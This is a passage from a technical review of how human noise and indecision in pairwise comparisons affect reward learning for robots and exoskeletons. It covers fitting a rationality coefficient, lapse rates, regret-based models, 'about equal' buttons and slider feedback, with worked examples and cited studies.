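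This tests the program's prediction as much as the wearer's consistency. The person who agreed only once may have answered erratically, or the program's prediction may have been wrong. Later results are similarly ambiguous. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), 13 people preferred the optimized settings to random ones 88% of the time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, report 90.7% for a hip exoskeleton. An 88% result could mean that the optimized settings were always better and the wearers chose correctly 88% of the time, or that the settings were better in 95% of the comparisons and the wearers chose correctly 92% of the time. Since random settings are often much worse than optimized ones, these figures also reveal little about near-tied pairs.

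The best repeat measurements come from people who adjusted the device themselves. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, had 24 people find their favorite ankle assistance several times while walking. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022) describes how participants moved a finger over a blank grid on a touch screen. They weren't told that one direction changed the peak torque and the other its timing. Across trials, the standard deviation of a person's favorite settings averaged 1.7 newton-meters for torque and 1.5% of the gait cycle for timing.

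*User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, a study of a hip device, cites this result as evidence that people identify their preferences repeatably. That is a fair reading for torque, since preferences ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-meters and the variation within a person was only about 15% of that range. The evidence is less convincing for timing, because preferred timings covered only 5.1% of the gait cycle, so the variation within a person was nearly 30% of the range.

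These numbers allow a rough prediction of how consistently people answer pair comparisons. Suppose a wearer's ideal torque averages 14 newton-meters and varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 1.7, and suppose they always choose the setting closer to their ideal at that moment. Offered 13 or 19, they will choose 19 only when their ideal is above 16, which is 12% of the time, so their answers to a repeated pair would agree 79% of the time. Offered 13 or 17, they would agree with themselves only 60% of the time. Offered 9 or 19, they would choose each setting half the time and agree with themselves only 50% of the time, although anyone could feel the difference between the two.

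The prediction is only an illustration. Part of the variation in self-tuning comes from people who stop searching when a setting feels good enough, which does not show how they would choose between two fixed settings. Some also comes from learning. First-time users wanted more torque as the experiment went on, while people with exoskeleton experience wanted more from the start. A first-time user who reverses an early answer may have learned something about the device.

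The order in which people try two options can also lead them to reverse an earlier answer. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, a pilot study of an exoskeleton that guides the legs, participants generally rated the last gait they felt as more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever gait it was. Someone still getting used to the device could pick the later gait each time, which would look like a contradiction if a repeated pair came in the opposite order and like consistency if it came in the same order.

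Some exoskeleton studies prevent or discard contradictions instead of counting them. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) spaced its gait settings according to what users could tell apart, which leaves out many of the pairs that people would answer inconsistently. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), participants both rated settings and compared them. Anyone who chose the setting they had rated lower had to repeat the rating and the comparison until the two agreed, and only the final answers went into the model. This may well help the program find a comfortable setting, but it makes people look more consistent in the data than they were.

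*ROIAL* (2020), in which three people rated 40 exoskeleton gaits on a four-point scale, names the high noise in those ratings as a limitation and proposes a separate study to measure it. The paper predicts that comparisons would be less noisy than ratings, because a comparison requires the wearer to remember only the previous gait. Its experiment could not test this because the final trials deliberately excluded gaits that the participant had already tried.

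## Fitting a rationality coefficient to people's answers

Match rates and self-consistency scores summarize how noisy people's answers are, but a program that learns from those answers needs a value for β. Many researchers assume one. They can instead estimate it with a calibration task, in which the experimenter tells the person which reward function to apply, collects some comparisons and finds the β that makes those answers most probable (maximum-likelihood estimation).

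### From answers to a coefficient

Suppose a person compares 20 pairs, each with a reward gap of 1, and picks the better trajectory 16 times. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the probability of this result is proportional to p¹⁶(1 − p)⁴, which is highest at p = 0.8. The choice rule says that p/(1 − p) = exp(β × gap), so exp(β) = 4 and β = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In general, k correct answers out of n at a gap of g give

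β = ln(k/(n − k))/g

Twenty answers don't determine β precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.5, so the person's true rate of correct answers at this gap could be anywhere from 57% to 92%. Halving the width of the interval would take about 80 answers.

When the gaps differ between pairs, the maximum-likelihood β makes the total gap across the pairs the person got right equal to the total the rule predicts. Each answer therefore counts in proportion to its gap, and answers on near-tied pairs barely affect the estimate.

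One mistake on an easy pair can lower the estimate of β so much that it no longer fits the person's answers on close pairs. Suppose the same person also judges 20 pairs at a gap of 5, where β = 1.39 predicts about one error in a thousand. The estimate hardly changes if all 20 answers are right, but it drops to about 0.73 if one is wrong. That value predicts 68% correct answers at a gap of 1, where the person got 80% right.

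If a person makes no errors, β has no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as β grows. A perfect score on 20 pairs with a gap of 1 still suggests that β is above about 1.8, since someone who was right only 86% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of achieving it. To get a single number, the experimenter has to set a maximum or use a prior for β, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

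### Why β needs a reward scale

The estimate depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward in the first example by 10 increases each gap from 1 to 10, so the same answers give (ln 4)/10 ≈ 0.139. Readers therefore need the reward scale to interpret a published β.

When the reward function is unknown, the program cannot separate β from the scale of the reward weights. A person with weights (1, 0) and β = 2 gives each answer with the same probability as a person with weights (2, 0) and β = 1. More data doesn't help, since only the product of β and the weights affects the answers. By convention, researchers either set β to 1 and let the weights grow or shrink, or fix the length of the weight vector and estimate β. The second convention gives β a definite value, but that value changes if the features are rescaled.

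A known quantity in the same units as the reward can be used to separate β from the reward's scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) considers people who compare allocations, each with a private cost and a payment. The method first recovers only the product of β and the person's cost parameter, then uses the known payments to separate the two. Robot comparisons usually involve no payments, so a calibration reward has to serve the same purpose.

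### Why a high guess does more harm than a low one

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether calibrating β is worth the effort. They studied comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot partway through a trajectory. They advise guessing low when no good estimate of β is available, and they support this advice with three propositions.

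The first, that the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes if the person never errs, does not always hold for comparisons. Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.8) and a pair differs by one unit in the first feature only. At β = 1, the true weights give the correct answer a probability of 65%, while the weights (1, 0) give it 73%, so the true weights are not the most likely ones. A weaker version holds if the questions cover all directions evenly, because these biases then cancel out and correct answers point toward the true weights at any positive β.

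The second proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises, from ignoring the answers at β = 0 to treating them as infallible when β is very large.

The third concerns mistakes. When a person passes up a better option, the probability of their answer under the true reward function is at most exp(−β × gap), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. A person whose real β is 1 chooses the worse option 12% of the time when the gap is 2. A robot that assumes β = 1 gives that mistake a probability of 12% under the true reward, but a robot that assumes β = 10 gives it about two in a billion, and so nearly rules out the true reward from then on.

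With the same overestimate, a single error does less damage on a near-tied pair. At a gap of 0.2, the robot with the correct coefficient assigns the wrong answer a probability of 45%, and the overconfident robot assigns it 12%. Errors are also more common at small gaps, so the expected damage is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it does. This is greatest for moderately close pairs, at a gap of about 1.3, where this person is right 78% of the time. It is about a third as large at a gap of 0.2 and a quarter as large at a gap of 4.

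Ghosal and colleagues then ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid whose tiles had four colors, each worth a different reward. The robot fitted β from five answers under each of four calibration rewards, then tried to infer a new reward from five more. They compared it with a robot that always used β = 1 and one that was given the true value. The fitted robot did about as well as the one given the true value. The default robot did much worse when the simulated person was noisier than β = 1 implies, but only slightly worse when the person was more accurate.

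This asymmetry appeared when the researchers measured how well the robot performed with the inferred reward. When they instead measured how far the inferred weights were from the true ones, underestimating β also made the results worse.

A wrong β can also lead the robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, but the default robot assumed 1 for both. It therefore underrated comparisons, and having the right β mattered a great deal for choosing which feedback to request. Guessing a low β is more sensible when interpreting answers than when selecting questions.

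### Simulated people with systematic biases

Real people may deviate from the choice rule in ways that no value of β can describe. To test whether fitting β would still help, Ghosal and colleagues simulated users with three kinds of bias. Myopic users gave too little weight to later rewards, users with an extremal bias responded mainly to the most intense moments, and optimists or pessimists misjudged how likely good outcomes were.

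For demonstrations, fitting β helped with myopia and the extremal bias but not with optimism. When the first two biases were combined, the performance loss was 0.37 for the default robot, 0.11 for the fitted one and 0.05 for one given the exact biases, on a scale where 1 means no better than random behavior. The fitted β stayed nearly constant across reward functions for myopic users. It varied for optimistic users, so a value from the calibration task did not transfer to the task of interest.

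A person comparing two finished trajectories doesn't need to predict what will happen, so optimism about outcomes should not affect the answer. Myopia can still affect it, and fitting β also improved learning from myopic comparisons, though only over a limited range of severity. The researchers programmed all these biases, so the results do not show how strong any of them is in real users.

### Seven people on a colored grid

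The paper's user study had seven participants, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers set one reward function aside, fitted β to the person's answers under the other four, and checked how well the robot could then infer the fifth. They did this for every participant and reward function, for 35 trials in total. Each β for comparisons was fitted to 20 answers, as in the worked example above.

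The demonstration task was deliberately much harder than the comparison task. For demonstrations, participants steered a dot with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the dot kept sliding if they did nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time. The screen showed the reward for each color, a trace of both paths and the number of steps each path took on each color, so a participant could work out which path was better by arithmetic.

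Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped most when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). For comparisons alone, the difference from the default was not significant (p = 0.34), which the researchers attribute to participants' nearly optimal answers. If the tests treated the 35 trials as independent, the p-values are too small, because each participant contributed five trials and each fit shared most of its data with the others. After a correction, the result for active selection may well remain significant, but the result for demonstrations may not.

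This study provides very little evidence about near-tied robot trajectories. Each path came with a printed tally, so participants didn't have to spot small differences in speed or height. Reaching the goal was worth 250 points, so any pair in which only one path reached it would have been trivial to compare. The paper does not break accuracy down by reward gap or report the participants' fitted coefficients. However, it shows that real people's β can differ enough between kinds of feedback to matter, at least when one kind is made deliberately hard.

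The calibration task also measures how accurately people apply someone else's rule. People might apply their own preferences more reliably, because they know them well, or less reliably, because they have never had to rank them. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes an experimenter can get a person to adopt a given reward function. When the reward is unknown, they suggest fitting β by averaging over the possible rewards, which requires fixing the reward scale first.

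### When the wrong reward looks like noise

All these estimates assume that people judge a trajectory by its total reward. Suppose someone consistently uses another criterion, which disagrees with the assumed reward on 4 of 20 pairs, where every pair has a reward gap of 1. The fitted β is 1.39, the same as for a person who often guesses. Under the reward this person actually uses, there are no errors, so β has no finite value.

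*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reports comparisons made by people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants first learned the rules of a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Rewards were in dollars. Most moves cost one or two, reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50. Participants then compared pairs of short clips, mostly three moves long.

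The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip, a total called the partial return. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead respond to regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. For a game without chance events,

regret = V(start) − (reward within the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that the van could still earn from a given position. Suppose each move costs 1, the goal is worth 50 and the van starts ten moves away, so V(start) = 40. Two moves toward the goal cost 2 and leave the van in a position worth 42, so the regret is 0. Two moves away also cost 2 but leave it in a position worth 38, so the regret is 4. By partial return the clips are exactly tied, and the choice rule predicts a coin toss. Most people would pick the first without hesitation.

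The researchers compared the models by cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to people's actual answers. They fitted a reward scale separately for each model so that neither benefited from its units. On 1,812 answers from 50 people, partial return scored 0.620 and regret 0.573, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A third model, which could weight the start, the clip and the end separately, scored 0.548.

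These losses would correspond to error rates of about 31%, 26% and 24% if every pair were equally hard and nobody answered "same". Neither condition holds, so the rates are only illustrative, but they show how much the apparent noise can depend on the model. The people and their answers were the same in all three cases, yet scoring the answers differently removed roughly a fifth of the errors under partial return.

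Knox and colleagues found more direct evidence for this in pairs with the same difference in partial return, for which the usual model predicts the same error rate. The answers still correlated with how much each clip had improved the van's position, so people were responding to something the model left out.

The effect would probably differ in size in other studies. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagreed, and such pairs may be rarer in a random sample. The problem also disappears if nothing happens by chance and the trajectories all run from the same start to a final state, because regret and total reward then rank them identically. It mainly affects short clips cut from a longer task, like those in the match-rate studies by Mu and colleagues. A labeler who rejects a clip of a walker because it is about to fall may be right about the robot and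 still disagree with the ranking based on reward within the clip.

Instructions can also change which model fits. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used similar delivery games. They either showed people each clip's partial return or regret, or trained them to compute one of the two. Both methods brought answers significantly closer to the chosen model. Changing only the wording of the question, to ask about immediate outcomes or about good decision-making, worked less reliably. A β fitted with one interface may therefore not apply to the same people using another.

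Missing features have a similar effect. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), 12 people pushed a JACO robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. They adjusted the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from a person. The researchers then calculated what β would have been for each push if the robot's model had included only some of these features. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), treats a low β as a sign that the robot's features may not capture what the person wants. The estimate is inversely proportional to how much effort the push appears to waste, so a push to level the cup produces a low β if the robot's model omits the cup's angle.

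A single push gives a finite estimate of β because effort is continuous, but a single comparison does not, since a right answer drives the estimate to infinity and a wrong one drives it to zero or below. An experimenter could repeat pairs to distinguish noise from a wrong reward. Someone who matches the reference on 80% of pairs because of independent random errors would agree with their own earlier answers 68% of the time, while someone who consistently applies a different reward would agree 100% of the time.

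### Errors that do not depend on the gap

People who are bored or press the wrong key make errors even when the gap is large. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random whatever the gap. Their contractors compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games, taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. With a lapse rate of λ, the chance of choosing A becomes

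P(A over B) = (1 − λ)/(1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))) + λ/2

At λ = 0.1, the error rate is 5% even on the most obvious pairs. Lapses also limit how much the robot can learn from one answer. Without lapses, an answer at a gap of 10 with β = 1 favors one reward function over its opposite by about 22,000 to 1. With a 10% lapse rate, the ratio is at most 19 to 1.

With λ ≈ 0.1 and β ≈ 1.6, the lapse model almost exactly predicts the rates in the earlier example, 16 correct answers out of 20 at a gap of 1 and 19 out of 20 at a gap of 5. But a model with two parameters will nearly always fit two results well. A group of people with different values of β can produce the same pattern without any lapses. If half the group has β = 3 and the other half has β = 0.3, the group is right 76% of the time overall at a gap of 1 and 91% at a gap of 5. A single coefficient would have to be 1.17 to match the first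 figure and 0.46 to match the second.

The 10% was an assumption, and Knox and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper doesn't explain the choice. They fitted the lapse rate to their own data instead, but this didn't improve any of their three models. The losses were identical to three decimal places.

That result is weak evidence against lapses because the fit leaves out the people most likely to show them. Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 for poor scores on a comprehension test. They then excluded 35 of the remaining 85 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep over one in which it did not. Random answers would sometimes produce such a choice. If each person saw ten pairs of this kind, a 10% lapse rate would have led to the exclusion of 40% of them, close to the actual 41%. Many of the 35 may instead have misunderstood the game.

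Near-tied pairs provide almost no information about lapses, because attentive and inattentive people both get close to 50% of them correct. To estimate a lapse rate, a study has to include some pairs that any attentive person should get right, and keep the data from participants who get them wrong.

### Noise that varies from question to question

Using a single β also assumes that people pay equal attention to every feature of a trajectory. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) replaces β with one coefficient per feature, and these can change with each question. For example, a robot might direct the person's attention to clearance from a box and, for that question, use a high coefficient for clearance and low ones for the other features. The robot sets these values in advance as an assumption about attention, rather than estimating them from people's answers.

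Fitting a separate coefficient for each feature to comparisons would be difficult. Each coefficient multiplies the weight of its feature, so a person who fails to notice collisions gives the same answers as one who doesn't mind them. Coefficients that vary with the robot's state have the same problem. If people pay less attention while the arm blocks their view of the gripper, their answers look as though nothing important happens then. A calibration reward that includes the neglected feature could help distinguish not noticing it from not caring about it, as could asking a few questions with and without a prompt to look at it.

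Varying β can also give less weight to suspect answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for comparisons of language model text, adjusting β for individual comparisons according to how much cognitive bias is likely to have affected them. The same approach could reduce the influence of robot comparisons that people make late in a long session, but someone would first have to measure how much worse those answers are.

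*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) changes the choice rule in another way. In its model, similar trajectories affect a decision together instead of each counting separately, and this explained people's behavior better in a user study. The change matters most when someone chooses from many options, as in a demonstration. With only two trajectories, a correction for similarity should cancel out, because A is as similar to B as B is to A, so it would do little to explain errors on near-tied pairs.

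Another alternative changes only the shape of the curve. Programs that learn a reward function with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that does not require a weighted sum of features, commonly assume that people perceive each trajectory's reward with a normally distributed error. If that error has standard deviation σ, the chance of a correct answer is Φ(gap/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If this curve and the logistic one both give 80% accuracy at a gap of 1, they predict error rates of 0.6% and 1.5%, respectively, at a gap of 3. Telling them apart would take about a thousand answers at that gap, and a lapse rate of even 2% would hide the difference. The choice between the curves hardly matters for near-tied pairs.

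### Published values

Published coefficients fitted to people's comparisons of real robot trajectories, with a stated reward scale, are hard to find. The closest comes from the delivery game, where the model with separate weights gave a coefficient of 0.34 per dollar for reward within the clip. If two clips start and end in equally good positions, this predicts 58% correct answers when their rewards differ by 1 dollar, 80% at 4 dollars and 97% at 10 dollars. The estimate pools all 50 people, so it may not describe any of them well.

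Other studies fit related quantities. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes user studies in which people answered questions about a Fetch robot with a slider. The noise setting for those answers, 0.35, came from a pilot in which three men aged 27 to 40 each answered 30 random questions. It applies to slider positions, and converting it into a β for strict queries requires further assumptions.

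| Study | What people judged or did | Reward scale | Sample | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues | Compared short clips of a van on a grid | Dollars, with ±50 for the main outcomes | 50 people after exclusions, 1,812 answers | 0.34 per dollar within the clip |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Compared paths on a colored grid | Points per tile, plus 250 for the goal | 7 people, 20 comparisons per fit | Separate fits per person, without published values |
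| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Compared clips of a van after training | Points, with the scale chosen by grid search | 10 people per condition, up to 500 answers | Best of 25 candidate scales for each model |
| *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* | Pushed a JACO arm | Effort of the push | 12 people | One β per push |
| *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* | Answered with a slider about a Fetch robot | Eight features, each from 0 to 1 | 3 people, 30 questions each | Slider noise of 0.35 |

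The β of 0.34 is per dollar, so it doesn't carry over to a robot arm. A more useful figure to publish alongside β would be the gap at which people are right 75% of the time, which is ln 3/β, or about 3.2 dollars in the delivery game. Readers could compare this with the gaps in the study's own questions to see what share of the pairs were close to tied for the people answering.

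## What "about equal", skip and slider answers do to the data

A strict query forces an undecided person to guess between trajectories. An "about equal" button, a skip button or a slider lets them avoid guessing, and each gives the robot different data. Simulated users give fewer wrong answers when they have an "about equal" option, but this doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, because someone who declines to choose cannot choose wrongly. Researchers have hardly tested the effect on real people.

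### The threshold model

Bıyık and colleagues extend the logistic choice rule with a model of indifference that K. Krishnan published in 1977. It adds the indifference threshold δ. If g is the reward gap R(A) − R(B) and β is 1, the chances of the three answers are

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(δ − g))

P(B) = 1/(1 + exp(δ + g))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

The probabilities add up to one, and when δ = 0 the model reduces to the ordinary choice rule. The model is equivalent to assuming that a person perceives the reward gap with a random error and says "about equal" whenever the perceived gap is smaller than δ in either direction.

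With δ = 1, a person comparing two trajectories with equal rewards picks each 27% of the time and says "about equal" 46% of the time. If the rewards differ by 2, they pick the better trajectory 73% of the time and the worse one 5% of the time, and say "about equal" 22% of the time. Under a strict query, they would pick the worse one 12% of the time.

| Reward gap | Picks the better | Picks the worse | Says "about equal" | Wrong under a strict query | Wrong among actual choices |
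|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 23% | 46% | 45% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% | 22% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

At a gap of 2, the button reduces wrong answers from 12 to 5 in every 100 questions. Only 78 of the 100 questions lead to a choice, so about 6% of the choices are wrong. In this model the button only removes choices and never turns a wrong one into a right one. Of the 22 choices it removes here, 7 would have been wrong and 15 right.

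On near-tied pairs, the button reduces the number of wrong answers but hardly improves the accuracy of the choices people still make. At a gap of 0.2, wrong answers fall from 45 to 23 per 100 questions, but people who choose are still wrong 43% of the time.

It is easiest to think of δ as the reward gap at which a person picks the better trajectory half the time. Bıyık and colleagues call it the minimum perceivable difference, but it is not a sharp limit, since a person with δ = 1 still picks one of two equally good trajectories 54% of the time. If β is not 1, the researchers multiply the rewards by β but leave δ as it is, so the gap becomes δ/β. A δ of 1 therefore means a gap of 1 for someone with β = 1 and a gap of 0.1 for someone with β = 10.

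### What a robot can learn from a tie

In the earlier example of the arm and the box, trajectory A keeps two units more clearance and trajectory B stays two units lower. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to three kinds of person: one who cares only about clearance, one who cares only about staying low, and one who cares about both equally and so finds the pair tied.

No single answer to a strict query can make the balanced person more probable. The balanced person picks A half the time, the clearance person 88% of the time and the lowness person 12% of the time. After the answer "A", the probability of the balanced person is 0.5/(0.88 + 0.12 + 0.5), which is still one third. An "about equal" answer raises it to 51%, because the balanced person gives that answer 46% of the time and the other two each give it 22% of the time. With strict queries, the robot would have to ask twice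 and get opposite answers to reach a similar probability (54%).

An "about equal" answer teaches the robot almost nothing when the two motions look alike. The reward gap is then close to zero for all three people, so each of them would give that answer nearly half the time. The threshold model accounts for this automatically because it compares how likely each person was to give the answer.

Programs that learn a reward with a neural network often have no δ. They adjust the network to reduce a loss, which for a choice of A is −log P(A over B). For a tie they can use a half-and-half label, with the loss

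−½ log P(A over B) − ½ log P(B over A)

An "about equal" answer can be recorded as a label that gives each trajectory a 50% chance of being preferred. The cross-entropy loss for that label is smallest when the network gives both trajectories the same reward. Christiano and colleagues used this label when people called two clips equally good, and left out pairs that people said they could not compare.

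If people follow the threshold model, the half-and-half label gives too little weight to their "about equal" answers. After such an answer, the threshold model with δ = 1 favors a gap of 0 over a gap of 2 by 2.1 to 1, and over a gap of 4 by 11 to 1. The half-and-half label gives ratios of only 1.5 to 1 and 3.8 to 1.

Treating "about equal" as a half-and-half label can also do harm if the person meant something else. Suppose two videos of a robot arm look the same, but the gripper squeezes the can much harder in one of them. A viewer who cares about contact force cannot see the difference and presses "about equal". The robot then learns from the half-and-half label that force does not matter, whereas it would have learned nothing from a skip. A single "can't decide" button mixes these cases, so no one way of handling it in training suits them all. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't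 tell" would help, provided people use them as intended.

### What discarding removes

Programs usually discard skips, as in the exoskeleton study by Tucker and colleagues, and some discard ties as well.

Ignoring "about equal" answers can cause little direct loss of information. In the example with three kinds of person, a strict query gives the robot 0.32 bits on average about which kind is answering. A weak preference query gives 0.39 bits, or 0.36 if the program ignores every "about equal" answer. Most of the information is in the choices, which are more reliable once people can opt out. The loss mainly affects people with balanced tastes, because they give the most "about equal" answers and those answers distinguish them from the others.

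Dropping ties also biases the sample of remaining answers, which is harder to notice. If people follow the threshold model with β = 1 and δ = 1, fitting the ordinary choice rule to their answers without the ties will give an estimated β between about 1.2 and 1.5, depending on the gaps, so people will look less noisy than they are. A robot that uses this β to interpret strict queries will give the answers too much weight. Ghosal and colleagues argued that overestimating β is usually more harmful than underestimating it.

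Discarding skipped pairs also gives more weight to people who skip less. If two people are each shown 100 pairs and one skips half, the pooled data contain 100 choices from one person and 50 from the other. The learned reward then leans toward the person who skips less, who may just be less careful. Discarding can also change which kinds of pairs remain. If people mostly skip pairs in which both trajectories go wrong in different ways, the remaining data contain little information about which failure is worse.

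Discarding ties makes a comparison between two robots, or any two systems, look more decisive. If 45 people out of 100 prefer system A, 35 prefer B and 20 call it a tie, A leads by 10 percentage points when each tie counts as half a vote for each side, and by 12.5 when ties are discarded.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines this effect in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% across the closely matched pairs. Including ties reduced the smallest estimated margins between models, and the paper concludes that discarding them gives a best-case picture. Because the votes concern text, these rates can't be applied to robot trajectories, but ties enter the margin calculation in the same way.

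### Weak queries in simulation

The evidence that an "about equal" option reduces wrong answers comes from simulations in which Bıyık and colleagues compared weak and strict queries, with δ fixed at 1. The user study in the same paper used only strict queries, so it provides no evidence about how an "about equal" button affects human errors.

The simulations covered an abstract control problem, a car, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and the Fetch arm. The researchers drew 100 random sets of reward weights and had simulated users answer by the choice rule or by the threshold model. Weak queries consistently led to fewer wrong answers, and the robot learned faster.

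The chance of picking the worse trajectory in any given pair is 1/(1 + exp(δ + gap)), which is lower for any positive δ than for δ = 0. The simulation was therefore almost certain to show fewer wrong answers. Faster learning was less certain in advance, because the robot also gets fewer choices to learn from.

δ also determines how often simulated users decline to choose. The researchers scaled each feature to a variance of 1 under random actions and gave the weight vectors a length of 1. If the features vary roughly independently, the reward gap between two random trajectories has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and users with δ = 1 would call about a third of random pairs equal.

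In an appendix, the robot had to learn the threshold δ along with the reward weights instead of knowing it in advance. Each simulated user had their own δ between 0 and 2, so on exactly tied pairs some users would never say "about equal" and others would say it 76% of the time. The robot still did better with weak queries than with strict ones, though not as well as when it knew δ. The robot also assumed the correct form of the model, so this result doesn't cover cases where that form is wrong.

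Bıyık and colleagues also recognized that weak queries could speed up learning either by reducing wrong answers or through the information in "about equal" answers. They examined this with 100 more simulated users answering weak queries. In one version, the robot learned from "about equal" answers. In the other, it ignored them and removed the pair from its list of possible questions. Using the answers improved learning for the car, the tossing robot and the Fetch arm, but made very little difference in the abstract control problem. "About equal" answers are therefore usually worth keeping when users follow the threshold model exactly.

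### Sliders instead of buttons

Robotics researchers had modeled indecision before this. Holladay and colleagues did so in a 2016 workshop paper on user uncertainty and noise. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) also did so, and combined comparisons with questions about individual features. Bıyık and colleagues cite the 2018 paper for its "about equal" option, and the workshop paper for its choice model and for the finding that difficult questions can frustrate users. They cite neither as evidence that people make fewer errors when they can express indifference.

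Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the buttons with a slider. Its position runs from −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, through 0 to 1, a strong preference for the other. In their model, a person without noise sets it to

position = gap/(α × largest possible gap)

and stops at the end of the scale if the result is beyond −1 or 1. The parameter α describes how readily a person uses the ends. Someone with α = 0.25 reaches the end at a quarter of the largest possible gap, while someone with α = 1 reaches it only at the largest gap. The same position can therefore stand for very different gaps, and the robot has to learn α for each person.

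In theory, a slider answer gives much more information than a strict choice. Without noise, a choice shows only which trajectory has the higher reward, while a slider position between the ends also shows the size of the difference, which gives an equation that the reward weights must satisfy. Wilde and colleagues prove that, without noise, slider answers never leave a larger worst-case error than choices on the same pairs.

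Real slider answers are noisy. In the three-person pilot, their standard deviation was 0.35 on a scale only 2 units long. If the noise-free position were 0.1, one step from the center, a person with that much noise would put the slider on the wrong side 33% of the time and exactly in the center 11% of the time. People still guess on near-tied pairs when they use a slider, but they can guess close to the center, where a wrong answer misleads the robot less.

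The main simulations used a noise level of 0.1. After 20 questions chosen to be informative, the weights learned with a slider were closer to the true weights than those learned with "about equal" buttons, by about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The robot's best trajectory earned 100% of the achievable reward with the slider and 97% with the buttons. Wilde and colleagues tested strict choice only in simulation, where it did slightly worse than the buttons.

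They then ran two online studies in which people watched a Fetch robot serve a drink and judged pairs of its trajectories. Each participant answered ten questions in each condition. In the first study, with 18 people, both formats used randomly chosen questions, and a third condition combined the slider with informative questions. In the second, with 14 people, both formats used informative questions. Ten more slider questions then tested how well the learned reward predicted each person's answers.

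| Questions | Format | Prediction score (log-likelihood) | Rating of the final trajectory, 1–5 | Ease, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 18 people | "About equal" buttons | −51.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Random, 18 people | Slider | −36.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Informative, 14 people | "About equal" buttons | −46.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Informative, 14 people | Slider | −28.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The slider led to better predictions (p < 0.001), but people found it harder to use (p < 0.01). The two formats did not differ significantly in how expressive people found them or in how well the robot's final trajectory suited people. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions may have been enough to find a good trajectory in such a simple task.

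The predictions were poor even with the slider. It has 21 positions, so a program that gave them all equal probability would score about −30 on ten questions, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms. The slider with informative questions scored only slightly higher than that. The buttons scored far lower, which means the program often made confident predictions that turned out wrong.

The size of the difference is also puzzling. In simulations with a noise level of 0.3, close to the pilot's 0.35, the two formats had nearly the same prediction scores, but with real users the scores were 15 to 17 points apart. Real users must have differed from the simulated ones in some way that made predictions from button answers worse.

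One possible explanation is that people have habits with a slider, such as staying near the center, which the robot can learn only from slider answers. A reward learned from buttons would then predict slider positions badly even if it ranked the trajectories correctly. To check this, Wilde and colleagues repeated the analysis for the first study, testing on three slider answers and three button answers. The slider still did better (p < 0.05). But half of the test answers came from the slider, so habits could account for some of the remaining difference. A test on button answers alone would have been more convincing.

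The robot's model of the buttons may also have been wrong. The researchers modeled them as a slider with only three positions, so "about equal" covers everything up to halfway to either end. At a noise level of 0.35, this predicts "about equal" on 85% of exactly tied pairs, compared with 46% in the threshold model with δ = 1. If people reserve "about equal" for close calls, they will often choose a trajectory when the gap is modest, and the robot will infer a large gap from each of those choices. That would produce overconfident predictions, which score badly.

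Wilde and colleagues used a separate set of ten questions for each condition. They compared what a robot learns from each format, but not how accurately the same person judges the same pair with a slider and with buttons.

### How often people decline to choose

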